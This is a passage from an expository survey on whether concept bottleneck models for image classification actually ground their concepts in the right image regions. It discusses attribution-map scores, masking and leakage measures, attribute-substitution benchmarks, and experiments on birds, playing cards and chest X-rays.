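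They also measured the distance from the brightest pixel of each map to the relevant body part, which the bird dataset marks with a single point. For the independent model, this distance averaged around 100 pixels with layer-wise relevance propagation, in images 299 pixels wide. Plain gradients gave similar distances, and Integrated Gradients gave distances about a third larger for most parts.

A distance of 100 pixels is close to chance. If a part is at the centre of a 299-pixel square, a randomly chosen pixel is on average about 114 pixels away, and the average is greater for parts nearer the edge. But the position of the single brightest pixel can be largely accidental in a noisy map, so this result may reflect the maps as much as the model.

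### Two scores for a map

The Energy Pointing Game uses the whole map instead of its peak. *Score-CAM* (2019) introduced it to check whether maps for objects fall inside a box drawn around the object. For concepts, let $A^+$ be the map with its negative values set to zero, and let $M$ be 1 inside the annotated region and 0 elsewhere. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls inside the region:

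$$\text{EPG} = \frac{\sum_{h,w} M_{h,w}\, A^+_{h,w}}{\sum_{h,w} A^+_{h,w}}.$$

Consider an invented map with nine cells, in which the wing occupies the two cells marked with an asterisk.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Centre | 0.3 | 0.6* | 0.2* |
| Bottom | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The positive values add up to 2.0, of which 0.8 is on the wing, so the score is 0.4. A map with the same value everywhere would score 2/9, or 0.22, because the wing covers two of the nine cells. Scores for small parts are therefore low even when the map is better than a uniform one, so it helps to know the region's size before judging a score.

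The Concept Trustworthiness Score, by Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, depends only on the peak. They draw a box of 90 by 90 pixels centred on the brightest point of the map. An image counts as a hit if the annotated location of the part lies inside this box. The score is

$$S = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{1}{|I_c|} \sum_{x \in I_c} \mathbb{1}\{\text{part of } c \text{ inside the box}\},$$

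where $C$ is the number of concepts, $I_c$ is the set of images that contain concept $c$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss.

Suppose the map for "black forehead" peaks at pixel (100, 80), so the box runs from 55 to 145 horizontally and from 35 to 125 vertically. A forehead marked at (130, 110) is a hit, and one marked at (180, 90) is a miss. If three of the four images with a black forehead are hits, that concept scores 0.75. If two of the ten images with a white belly are hits, that concept scores 0.20. The model's score is the average of the two, 0.475, which Huang and colleagues multiply by 100 to get 47.5.

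A map can score well on trustworthiness but badly in the Energy Pointing Game, for example if it is spread evenly over the bird with a slight peak at the forehead.

### Results across eight backbones

Huang and colleagues used their score to audit several kinds of concept bottleneck model on the bird photographs. They tested each kind with eight backbones, the pretrained image networks inside the concept predictor. They cropped every photograph to the bird and made the maps with Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM that gave the best results of the methods they tried. The first five backbones in the table are convolutional networks, and the last three are transformers, which process an image as a set of patches.

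| Backbone | Trustworthiness, plain CBM | Trustworthiness, hard CBM | Species accuracy, plain CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 22.6 | 26.4 | 77.2% |
| ResNet34 | 21.1 | 25.2 | 79.1% |
| ResNet152 | 18.9 | 20.6 | 79.5% |
| DenseNet121 | 24.6 | 28.1 | 78.8% |
| DenseNet161 | 26.2 | 20.7 | 80.4% |
| DeiT-Ti | 13.7 | 15.8 | 78.3% |
| DeiT-S | 12.4 | 12.9 | 79.6% |
| Swin-S | 11.7 | 10.4 | 81.5% |

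In the plain model, the peak was near the right part in only 12% to 26% of cases. The backbone with the best species accuracy, Swin-S, had the lowest trustworthiness. Using hard concept scores made little difference, as one would expect if leakage and locality are separate problems.

These scores look even worse compared with chance. Networks like these usually take images of 224 by 224 pixels. At that size the box covers 16% of the image, so a randomly placed peak would score at most about 16. All three transformers scored below that with the plain model, though this may be partly because Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks.

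Two other designs did better on convolutional backbones. Label-free CBMs, which get their concepts from a language model and their labels from CLIP, scored 28 to 32. Post-hoc CBMs, which add a concept layer to an already trained network, scored 34 to 46. With the transformers, both scored between 11 and 18. Huang and colleagues' own model, built from learned image parts, scored 42 to 71 across all eight backbones, but it produces its own maps, so the mapping method differs as well as the model.

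### CBM-Bench

*CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) collects tests of properties that concept and task accuracy don't measure. For models trained on concept labels, these properties are spatial grounding, leakage, how distinct the concepts are from each other, how much the prediction relies on a few concepts, and whether a concept's map highlights similar-looking evidence in different images. The Energy Pointing Game is one of the grounding tests.

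They ran it on three datasets with marked regions: the bird photographs, PartImageNet, which has 40 part concepts such as "car side mirror" for 158 classes, and a subset of Pascal-Part, which has 89 part concepts for 20 classes. The Pascal-Part subset contains only images with a single annotated object, to avoid confusion between objects.

The comparison covers six models, all with the same ResNet50 backbone and each trained three times. They are the plain CBM; the concept embedding model (CEM); MCBM, which is designed to limit each score to information about its own concept; Havasi and colleagues' hard model (AR-CBM); and two versions of SCBM, which models how concepts vary together. Each value below is an average over concepts and training runs.

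| Dataset and method | Plain CBM | AR-CBM | SCBM-A | SCBM-G | CEM | MCBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, Grad-CAM | 0.280 | 0.376 | 0.371 | 0.344 | 0.403 | 0.260 |
| CUB, Guided Grad-CAM | 0.652 | 0.646 | 0.684 | 0.663 | 0.676 | 0.525 |
| CUB, Input×Gradient | 0.219 | 0.271 | 0.293 | 0.258 | 0.288 | 0.293 |
| PartImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.112 | 0.164 | 0.135 | 0.141 | 0.145 | 0.174 |
| PartImageNet, Guided Grad-CAM | 0.197 | 0.230 | 0.213 | 0.213 | 0.221 | 0.220 |
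| PartImageNet, Input×Gradient | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.109 | 0.118 | 0.118 | 0.117 |
| Pascal-Part, Grad-CAM | 0.064 | 0.074 | 0.067 | 0.062 | 0.066 | 0.056 |
| Pascal-Part, Guided Grad-CAM | 0.082 | 0.099 | 0.084 | 0.080 | 0.085 | 0.075 |
| Pascal-Part, Input×Gradient | 0.050 | 0.056 | 0.048 | 0.052 | 0.051 | 0.059 |

Input×Gradient multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. The plain CBM had low pointing scores on these datasets even though it predicted 95% to 99% of concepts correctly.

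The annotated region sizes that Alshami and colleagues list for the training images average about 12% of the image for CUB, 7% for PartImageNet and 5% for Pascal-Part. A uniform map would therefore score roughly 0.12, 0.07 and 0.05. On Pascal-Part, most of the Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient scores in the table are barely above the uniform level, and some are below it. On PartImageNet, the plain CBM's Grad-CAM score is about one and a half times the uniform level.

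The CUB scores are higher, but the test seems easier. The regions listed for CUB are whole birds, not wings or beaks, so the scores apparently measure how much of the attribution falls on the bird. They can't show whether "black wing" depends on the wing or the head. Even by this lenient standard, Grad-CAM put 72% of the plain model's positive attribution outside the bird.

Switching attribution methods changes the score more than switching models does. For the plain CBM on CUB, the score is 0.28 with Grad-CAM, 0.65 with Guided Grad-CAM and 0.22 with Input×Gradient. With Grad-CAM, the six models' scores range only from 0.26 to 0.40.

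The ranking of the models also varies with the attribution method. Alshami and colleagues calculated rank correlations between methods, where 1 means that two methods rank the six models identically and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. On CUB, the correlation was 0.54 between Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM, and −0.03 between Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient. On Pascal-Part, these correlations were 0.94 and −0.37. Six models are too few for precise correlations, but these results give little reason to call one model better grounded than another based on its pointing score.

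### Whether the maps are at fault

An unreliable attribution method could produce a bad map from a good model. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of a test that distinguished a faulty model from a faulty attribution method, so they derived Integrated Gradients from a list of desirable properties, such as completeness.

Those properties alone don't single out Integrated Gradients. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that each proof singling it out fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves give an example where reasonable methods disagree. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while a method from the theory of cost sharing gives half each to $x_1$ and $x_2$. They call the preference for one answer over the other "somewhat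 subjective".

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), however, describes two tests of whether a map depends on the model at all. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and compares the maps before and after. A map that explains what the network has learned should change when its weights are randomised. The second trains networks on randomly shuffled labels until they have memorised them, then compares their maps with those of normally trained networks.

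Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed these checks. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines without any training. Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient gave mixed results. The signs of their values became unrelated to the original signs almost immediately, but a bird's outline remained visible after several groups of layers had been randomised.

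The highest scores in CBM-Bench come from Guided Grad-CAM. A method that traces edges would put much of its attribution on a sharply focused bird whatever the model had learned, so the score of 0.65 is weak evidence of grounding. The whole-bird maps that Margeloiu and colleagues made with Integrated Gradients are also weaker evidence than they seem, because that method tends to reproduce the bird's outline. Their leg result holds up better, because plain gradients missed the leg too.

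Passing the checks doesn't prove that a map is correct, and a failure doesn't always rule it out. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task and the images. When only one of several objects in an image determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed a modified version of the check. But most of these concepts require distinguishing parts of one object, such as a bird's wing and head, which is harder than distinguishing two objects.

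Grad-CAM has a weakness that tests with random weights don't detect. It relies on each cell in the last feature map describing the corresponding part of the image, but Huang and colleagues point out that deep networks don't guarantee this alignment. If a cell over the belly contains information from the head, Grad-CAM would place the evidence in the wrong spot even for a well-grounded concept.

Still, faulty maps are unlikely to fully explain the low scores. With the same DenseNet121 backbone and Grad-CAM++ method, Huang and colleagues' post-hoc CBM scored 46.4 and the plain CBM 24.6, so the maps can reflect differences between models. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues later found, using playing cards, that attribution maps highlighted the right symbols in some models. A low score is therefore a reason to suspect a problem with a concept, but it can't show on its own how much of that problem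 lies in the model.

In an example from Huang and colleagues, a plain CBM gave a bird an 86.4% probability of having a grey forehead, and Grad-CAM placed the evidence on the underside of the body. They then tested the prediction without a map by removing the head from the photograph, and the probability fell only to 82.7%.

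## Testing a concept by changing the image

Huang and colleagues removed the bird's head, and the result can be interpreted without an attribution map. With the forehead gone, most of the remaining score must come from something else. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes such tests as input-output experiments. They measure how the network responds to changed pixels, while a gradient-based map only estimates that response from derivatives.

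A concept's score should change when we hide or alter the concept's own pixels, and stay the same when we change unrelated pixels. For both tests, we have to decide which pixels belong to the concept and what to replace the changed pixels with, and both decisions can affect the result.

### Which pixels belong to a concept

Suppose an image $x$ consists of $m$ pixel values, numbered from 1 to $m$. The local region of concept $j$, which Raman and colleagues write as $\mathcal{L}_j(x)$, is a minimal subset of $\{1, \dots, m\}$ that determines the concept. The region depends on the image, because a red fruit can occupy different pixels in different images.

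There can be more than one minimal set. If both of a crow's wings are visible, either one is enough to establish "black wing", so under a strict reading, only one wing would be included and a predictor would be wrong to use the other. For photographs, Raman and colleagues instead use annotations, either a box around an object or a marked point on a body part.

Raman and colleagues set global concepts aside as uninformative because the local region of such a concept is the whole image. Their measures couldn't detect, for example, whether a predictor of "outdoor scene" relies on a photographer's watermark.

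### Three measures of locality

All three measures compare concept scores, which range from 0 to 1, before and after a change to the image. The formulas below are for a single image $x$ with $k$ concepts.

Locality leakage is the largest change in a concept's score that one can produce by altering only pixels outside its local region, averaged over the concepts:

$$h_{\text{leak}}(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \ \max_{x'} \big| g_j(x') - g_j(x) \big|, \qquad \text{where } x'_a = x_a \text{ for every } a \in \mathcal{L}_j(x).$$

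Despite its name, this measure differs from leakage in the usual sense. A value of 0 means that no pixel outside the local region matters, and a value near 1 means that outside pixels can push almost every score from one extreme to the other. Nobody can try every possible $x'$, so Raman and colleagues search with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts only the outside pixels in the direction that changes the score most. The search can miss the worst case, so the true value may be higher than the measured one.

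Locality intervention uses real images instead of artificial ones. It compares $x$ with the other images in the dataset $X$ that have the same true value for the concept, and takes the largest difference in score:

$$h_{\text{int}}(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \ \max_{x' \in X,\; c'_j = c_j} \big| g_j(x') - g_j(x) \big|.$$

Locality masking hides part of the image. Let $M(x, j)$ be the image after a constant, such as black, has replaced every pixel in concept $j$'s local region, and let $S_j(x)$ be the set of concepts whose regions don't overlap with that of concept $j$. There are two values:

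$$h_{\text{rel}}(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \big| g_j(M(x, j)) - g_j(x) \big|,$$

$$h_{\text{irr}}(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{|S_j(x)|} \sum_{i \in S_j(x)} \big| g_j(M(x, i)) - g_j(x) \big|.$$

For "black wing", the relevant value is the change in the score when the mask covers the wing. The irrelevant value is the average change when the mask covers the beak, the tail or another separate part. A grounded predictor should have a high relevant value and a low irrelevant one.

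The maximum relevant value depends on how common the concept is. Suppose a grounded predictor gives the correct score, 0 or 1, when the region is visible, and the concept's overall frequency $p$ when it is hidden. Hiding the region then changes the score by $1 - p$ in images that show the concept and by $p$ in the others, for an average change of $2p(1-p)$. This is 0.5 for a concept present in half of the images, but only 0.18 for one present in a tenth.

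### Scenes with independent shapes

Raman and colleagues measured locality leakage on synthetic scenes with one, two, four or eight locations, each containing either a square or a triangle. The concepts are "is square" and "is triangle" for each location. The shapes are independent, so the shape at one location gives a network no information about the shape at another.

The training sets had 256 scenes when each scene contained one or two shapes, and 1,024 when each contained four or eight. The concept predictors were convolutional networks with three to seven layers. After 50 passes through the training data, all of them predicted every concept and task label correctly.

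Locality leakage was still at least 0.4 in every case, and above 0.9 for the seven-layer networks on all four kinds of scene. Changes elsewhere in the image could move the left shape's score almost all the way from 0 to 1, even when the shape itself stayed the same.

Deeper networks generally had higher leakage. They also had more weights and larger receptive fields (a receptive field is the patch of the image that can influence one unit), so Raman and colleagues held the number of weights constant in one test and the receptive field size constant in another. The seven-layer networks still reached a leakage of 1.0 in both tests. But the effect of depth may be specific to convolutional networks. In fully connected networks with one to three layers, leakage ranged from 0.47 to 0.97 and did not rise consistently with depth.

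These numbers are so high partly because the maximum in the formula covers all real-valued inputs, including ones that no camera could produce. For example, an invented score for "left square" could be $\sigma(4 + 0.01z)$, where the square contributes the 4 and $z$ is a single pixel on the right. When $z$ is 0, the score is 0.98. If $z$ can only vary between 0 and 1, the score changes by less than 0.0002. If $z$ can be −1,000, the score can fall to 0.002, and the concept's locality leakage is 0.98.

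But a real image has thousands of such pixels, and many tiny effects can add up without any extreme values. Raman and colleagues repeated the search with a penalty for moving away from the original scene. A heavier penalty lowered the leakage, but they still found slightly altered scenes with values near 1. High locality leakage therefore shows that a network has not learned to ignore the rest of the image. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary images, which are unlikely to contain these optimised patterns.

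Several changes to training failed to remove the problem:

- **Early stopping.** Networks trained for 30 or more passes had perfect concept accuracy and leakage of at least 0.9. Stopping earlier reduced the leakage but also the accuracy.
- **Weight decay**, which penalises large weights. Strong weight decay brought leakage down to 0.5, again with a loss of accuracy.
- **Adversarial training**, which adds deliberately altered images to training. Leakage stayed between 0.6 and 0.9, and in shallow networks it was higher than without this training.
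- **A residual connection**, which lets information pass from the input to the label without going through the concepts. Other researchers had proposed it to reduce leakage in the usual sense, but locality leakage stayed near 1 in networks with five or seven layers.

All four were tested only on synthetic scenes and only against worst-case changes, so they might still help on photographs.

### Comparing real images

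Locality intervention avoids unrealistic images, but its formula doesn't quite match its purpose. Raman and colleagues describe it as changing features outside the local region while the concept stays the same, but the formula only requires the two images to share a concept value, so the pixels inside the region can differ too. For example, two photographs labelled "black wing" may show the wing from different angles and in different light. A predictor that used only the wing could score them 0.95 and 0.60, and the measure would count the 0.35 difference against it. This matters less in the synthetic scenes, where the squares probably look much alike.

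A low value can also be misleading. If a predictor gives every photograph of a black wing a score between 0.95 and 1, the measure can't exceed 0.05 for those photographs, whether the predictor relies on the wing, the head or the branch. The measure mainly reflects how consistent the scores are across the dataset, and it can't detect a shortcut that works on every image. Raman and colleagues used the measure to study the training data and found that its value falls when the data contain more combinations of concepts.

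### Hiding parts of birds and everyday objects

The masking experiments used the CUB bird photographs and Common Objects in Context (COCO), a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. For COCO, Raman and colleagues chose ten kinds of object at random and used the presence of each as a concept. The task was to predict whether an image contained any object from a fixed subset of the ten. To mask an object in COCO, they blacked out the box around it. For a bird part, they blacked out every pixel within 0.3 image widths of the part's marked point, except pixels closer to another part.

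They tested the plain CBM, the CEM, the label-free CBM and the probabilistic CBM (ProbCBM), which represents each concept as a probability distribution over vectors to express uncertainty.

| Dataset | Model | Relevant mask | Irrelevant mask | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Plain CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.006 |
| CUB | Label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 | 0.001 |
| CUB | CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.001 |
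| CUB | ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| COCO | Plain CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 | 0.049 |
| COCO | CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 | 0.004 |
| COCO | ProbCBM | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.016 |

On the bird images, hiding the part a concept describes changed the plain CBM's scores barely more than hiding a different part. In one example, the model predicted the same tail colour after a black patch covered the tail. Raman and colleagues conclude that the model infers the tail's colour from the body or head, and they prove that such guesses can be accurate when concepts are strongly correlated. The plain CBM did better on COCO, where hiding the relevant object had about one and a half times the effect of hiding a different object.

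Raman and colleagues also stress that the scores changed by no more than about 0.15 even when the mask covered the whole concept. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between relevant and irrelevant masks, because the score of a rare concept can't change much on average.

The bird labels may explain part of the result. They are assigned per class, so training rewards a predictor for keeping its score high even when the part is hidden. This could be useful, since a birdwatcher can also guess the colour of a hidden tail. Raman and colleagues object that such a score explains nothing about the tail, and that the guess will fail when the usual combination of features changes.

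They recommend CEMs and ProbCBMs as better at respecting locality, but the masking results only weakly support this. The irrelevant values are lower for these models, but so are the relevant ones. A predictor that gave every image a score of 0.5 would have a value of 0 in both columns without detecting anything. On COCO, the ProbCBM has the best ratio in the table, at three to one, yet hiding the object changed the model's score by only 0.024. The CEM's relevant and irrelevant values on COCO differ by 0.004, which is less than the reported uncertainty of either value.

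On the synthetic scenes, the models' ranking depends heavily on the measure. The plain seven-layer CBM had the worst locality leakage (1.000, compared with 0.724 for the CEM and 0.635 for the ProbCBM) but by far the best masking results, with a relevant value of 0.500 and an irrelevant value of 0.052. The CEM's values were 0.380 and 0.355, and the ProbCBM's were 0.384 and 0.329. If squares and triangles are equally common, a grounded predictor would have a relevant value of exactly 0.5. The masking values need some caution because, according to the table's caption, the researchers did not evaluate masking on the synthetic scenes.

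### What replaces the hidden part

A network can respond to a black patch itself. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out small squares in photographs and tested how ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, classified the altered images. Its predictions for a photograph of a flatworm included "crossword puzzle" and "jigsaw puzzle". Predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant squares were blacked out first, and were largely unrelated to the original content once a quarter of the image was black.

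The bird masks can be large too. A full circle with a radius of 0.3 image widths covers 28% of a square image, although neighbouring parts usually reduce the masked area. A single patch may disturb a network less than many scattered squares, but some of the change in the concept scores could still come from the black colour itself.

Irrelevant masks control for this effect only imperfectly. The formulas use absolute changes, so opposite effects can cancel. If hiding the wing lowers a score by 0.1 and the black patch raises it by 0.1, the measured change is zero. The masks also differ in size, so the control for a small eye may be a large belly. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026) keep the sign of each change and choose control regions of similar area from the same image. Saralajew and colleagues compare blurred bird parts with random and unrelated areas.

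Raman and colleagues ran two further checks on the birds. In the first, they filled the masked areas with average pixel values instead of black. The pattern was similar, and hiding the belly affected the scores for the back and forehead as much as those for the belly. In the second, they enlarged the mask over the tail from 1% to 30% of the image width. Confident predictions of tail colour and shape changed more as the mask grew, but not by much even at its largest. This counts against black patches causing most of the effect, because patches that disruptive should have changed the tail scores too.

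Transformers allow a cleaner test because they can skip the hidden patches of an image. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, skipping these patches often left a transformer's prediction unchanged, even when large parts of the image were missing.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) show in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* how much the method of removing image patches can matter. They removed patches from breast MRI scans in the order of importance given by different attribution maps and recorded how quickly a transformer classifier's confidence fell, with lower scores meaning a faster fall. When they filled the patches with an extreme black value, the best map scored 0.346 and a random order 0.355, so the map seemed almost useless. When the transformer skipped the patches instead, the scores were 0.336 and 0.512. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*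 (2025) likewise found that common ways of altering images often fail to separate valid maps from random ones.

A small gap between relevant and irrelevant masks, such as the plain CBM's 0.006 on the birds, could therefore come partly from the masks themselves. Alshami and colleagues left masking out of CBM-Bench because they worried about such artefacts, and tested with complete, realistic images instead.

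### Birds with one attribute replaced

Hiding a part removes evidence without making the concept false, so the correct new score isn't obvious. But if the image shows a blue jay with a yellow crown, the model should mark "yellow crown" as present and "blue crown" as absent. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) contains 38,400 synthetic photographs of this kind, with 50 for each of 768 combinations of 33 CUB species and 32 substituted attributes.

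An image generator asked for a blue jay with a yellow crown tends to produce an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues therefore generated two images in parallel from the same random noise, one of the blue jay with a yellow crown and one of any bird with a yellow crown. Generators of this type predict the noise in an image and remove it in small steps. Where the predictions for the two images were similar, the method averaged them, and where they differed, each image kept its own. The link between the images was strongest at the start and gradually disappeared, after which the researchers discarded the second image.

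The researchers made 500 images for each combination and used a model that answers questions about images to select the 50 that most clearly showed the new attribute. Four volunteers then checked samples, and the researchers dropped attributes that were correct in less than 90% of them. The volunteers rated the attributes they checked for the CBM tests as correct 98.9% of the time.

The test has two scores. Let $k^+$ be the inserted attribute, $k^-$ the removed one, and $\hat{c}_k(x)$ the model's yes-or-no prediction for attribute $k$. Over the set $D$ of edited images,

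$$S^+ = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{c}_{k^+}(x) = 1\}, \qquad S^- = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{c}_{k^-}(x) = 0\}.$$

$S^+$ is how often the model detects the new attribute, and $S^-$ is how often it correctly leaves out the old one. The first three rows below are simple strategies for comparison, and the others are Bader and colleagues' results.

| | $S^+$ | $S^-$ |
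|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 50% | 50% |
| Always answering "absent" | 0% | 100% |
| Always giving the species' usual attributes | 0% | 0% |
| Plain CBM, independent training | 40.8% | 51.6% |
| Plain CBM, joint training | 34.3% | 54.0% |
| CBM with a separate network per concept | 0.4% | 100.0% |
| CEM | 45.7% | 87.2% |
| People | 94.0% | 96.8% |

The two plain CBMs predicted about 97% of concepts correctly on CUB's own test photographs. In CBM-Bench, Alshami and colleagues ran the same test on six models and got similar results.

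| | Plain CBM | AR-CBM | SCBM-A | SCBM-G | CEM | MCBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $S^+$ | 28.3% | 33.9% | 33.9% | 30.7% | 32.6% | 32.9% |
| $S^-$ | 61.2% | 50.2% | 52.1% | 51.1% | 52.3% | 58.9% |

Bader and colleagues emphasise that every CBM detected the new attribute less often than a coin toss would. However, $S^+$ is hard to judge alone because a model can lower it by answering "absent" more often, as the model with separate networks does. Adding the two scores helps because a model that ignores the image and answers "present" at any fixed rate gets a total of 100%. The plain CBMs in Bader and colleagues' table reach 88% and 92%, and the six models in CBM-Bench reach between 82% and 92%. These totals are slightly worse than blind guessing, as one would expect if the models often reproduce the usual attributes of the species.

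The CEM is a clear exception, with a total of 133% in Bader and colleagues' test, but its total in CBM-Bench was 85%. The two versions of the CEM also differed on ordinary CUB photographs, predicting 81% and 96% of concepts correctly, so the model's advantage may come from how it was trained.

Two changes in training mostly raised one score while lowering the other. Alshami and colleagues found that giving the concept loss more weight generally raised $S^+$ and lowered $S^-$. When Bader and colleagues trained plain CBMs on each photograph's original labels instead of class-level labels, $S^-$ rose to 73.6% with independent training and 67.1% with joint training, but $S^+$ fell to 32.8% and 27.1%.

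A low $S^+$ could also mean that a predictor uses the crown but fails to recognise its colour in a synthetic image. Bader and colleagues reduced this risk by using only species that a classifier trained on CUB had identified in all 20 of their trial images. That shows the generator's style doesn't prevent the classifier from recognising these species, but scoring the concepts on unedited synthetic birds would be a more direct check.

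The substitutions aren't perfectly isolated either, because the generator draws the whole bird from scratch. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) addresses this problem in edited photographs by requiring enough change inside the target region and little outside it. In SUB, volunteers judged that 27 of the 33 species were still recognisable in more than half of their images. If a generated blue jay has the intended yellow crown, unintended changes elsewhere don't excuse a low $S^+$, but they make it harder to tell what the model relied on instead.

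Bader and colleagues also tested CLIP and five similar vision-language models, which had to choose one attribute from a group, such as the crown colours, or "none". They chose the inserted attribute in 39% to 47% of cases, well above the 9% expected by chance. But they chose the removed attribute in 18% to 27% of cases, two to three times as often as chance. These models weren't trained on CUB's class-level concept labels, so those labels can't be the only reason a model predicts a blue crown for a blue jay without one.

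## Why a concept attaches to the wrong features

A concept predictor can learn which pixels matter only by comparing images whose labels differ. Suppose two concepts, $a$ and $b$, are present in exactly the same training images, so that $c_a^{(i)} = c_b^{(i)}$ for every image $i$. Then for any function $h$ that maps an image to a score,

$$\sum_i L\big(h(x^{(i)}),\, c_a^{(i)}\big) = \sum_i L\big(h(x^{(i)}),\, c_b^{(i)}\big).$$

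A perfect detector of $b$ therefore has the same loss as a perfect detector of $a$, whichever of the two concepts the network is supposed to predict. Which detector the network learns depends on factors other than the labels, such as which pattern is easier to recognise.

Furby and colleagues suspected that inseparable concepts and inaccurate labels explained the poor grounding of models trained on bird photographs. To test this, they changed the dataset but kept the same concept bottleneck model.

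### Three sets of playing cards

Each generated image shows three playing cards on a random background, and the cards vary in size, rotation and position. The concepts are the individual cards, and the task is to name the hand in Three Card Poker. Every card labelled as present is visible. The dataset has three versions, each with 10,000 images.

| | Random cards | Poker cards | Class-level poker cards |
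|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 52 | 52 | 11 |
| Choice of cards | Random | Random within each type of hand, with all types equally common | The same three cards for every hand of a type |
| Possible combinations | 22,100 | 22,100, some used far more often | 6 |
| Concept accuracy | 99.93% | 99.91% | 99.99% |
| Positive relevance on the correct card | Mostly 70–80% | Mostly 70–80% | Scattered, mostly low |

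The last row gives the correct card's share of the positive relevance on all three cards, based on attribution maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation. A map unrelated to the concept would score about a third, and a network with the same architecture but no concept supervision scored 30% to 40%. For the random and poker cards, the maps highlighted the symbols on the correct card, and most of the negative relevance fell on the other two cards.

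These results show that an ordinary CBM can learn grounded concepts without any information about where they appear in the input. They also show that concept accuracy is a poor indicator of grounding, since it was highest on the dataset with the worst maps.

The class-level version uses these six hands:

| Hand | Cards |
|---|---|
| Straight flush | 2♥, 3♥, 4♥ |
| Three of a kind | 4♣, 4♦, 4♠ |
| Straight | 3♥, 4♣, 5♦ |
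| Flush | 4♦, 6♦, 9♦ |
| Pair | 5♣, 5♦, 10♥ |
| High card | 4♠, 5♦, 10♥ |

Furby and colleagues give the 2, 3 and 4 of hearts as an example of cards that always appear together. In their list of hands, this is true only of the 2 and the 4, because the 3 also appears in the straight. A detector for the 2 of hearts could therefore rely on the 2, the 4 or both with the same loss. It could not rely on the 3 alone, because it would then be wrong on every straight, but it could rely on a 3 of hearts with no 4 of clubs beside it. An image with the 2 but not the 4 would separate a detector that relies on the 2 from one that relies on the 4, but neither the training nor the validation images include one.

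The 4 of clubs appears in two three-card hands that have no other card in common. Its map highlighted the correct card, as did the map for the 4 of spades. The 5 of clubs also had a high share of relevance, but the maps for the 5 of diamonds and the 10 of hearts highlighted it too, so the model probably used that card to recognise the whole hand.

Identical labels explain at most part of the problem. Only four of the eleven cards have exactly the same labels as another card (the 2 and 4 of hearts, and the 6 and 9 of diamonds), yet eight had a low share of relevance. Another likely reason is that the dataset has only six hands, so a network can recognise a hand by whichever features are easiest to detect and then give high scores to its three cards.

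### The same test on chest X-rays

Furby and colleagues repeated the test on the chest X-rays in CheXpert. They trained some models on the original instance-level labels and others on class-level versions built around the most common combination of three, four or five findings. For evaluation, they used outlines of the findings drawn by two radiologists.

With instance-level labels, the maps for different findings highlighted clearly different parts of the X-ray, whereas with class-level labels they all highlighted similar parts. Even in the best case, however, an average of just under 40% of the positive relevance fell inside the radiologists' outlines.

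The X-ray figure isn't comparable with the 70% to 80% for cards. The card measure ignores the background and has a chance level of about a third. The X-ray measure covers the whole image, so its chance level is the share of the image inside the outline. The maps also came from Guided Grad-CAM, which failed the sanity checks by Adebayo and colleagues.

For some findings, such as lung opacity, the class-level models scored higher than the instance-level ones. Furby and colleagues attribute this to the models using the same features for every concept. If a model bases every concept prediction on one patch of lung, and that patch lies inside the outline for lung opacity, then lung opacity scores high, while a pacemaker elsewhere in the chest scores low. It therefore helps to compare the maps of different concepts with each other as well as with the outlines.

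Several differences could explain why the success with cards carried over only partly to X-rays. The X-ray labels, which software extracted from written reports, contain errors. The instance-level models predicted only about 75% of concepts correctly, and their AUC was below 0.5 for several findings, so some of the maps describe detectors that did not work. Findings also overlap in ways that cards do not. For example, fluid in the lungs also appears as an opacity.

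Furby and colleagues conclude that accurate labels and varied combinations are both critical. The card experiments support the need for variety, although the class-level version also has fewer concepts. They can't test the need for accuracy, because the labels are correct in all three versions. The X-ray experiments don't isolate the effect of accuracy either, because the network, the mapping method and the kind of image all changed at the same time.

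### How much correlation is too much

Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, controlled the correlation directly. They generated 10,000 images, each containing two to four 3D shapes drawn from six kinds, and varied how often a torus (a ring) appeared together with an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles). A correlation of 0 means the two shapes occur independently, and 1 means they always occur together. The test images had no correlation between the two shapes.

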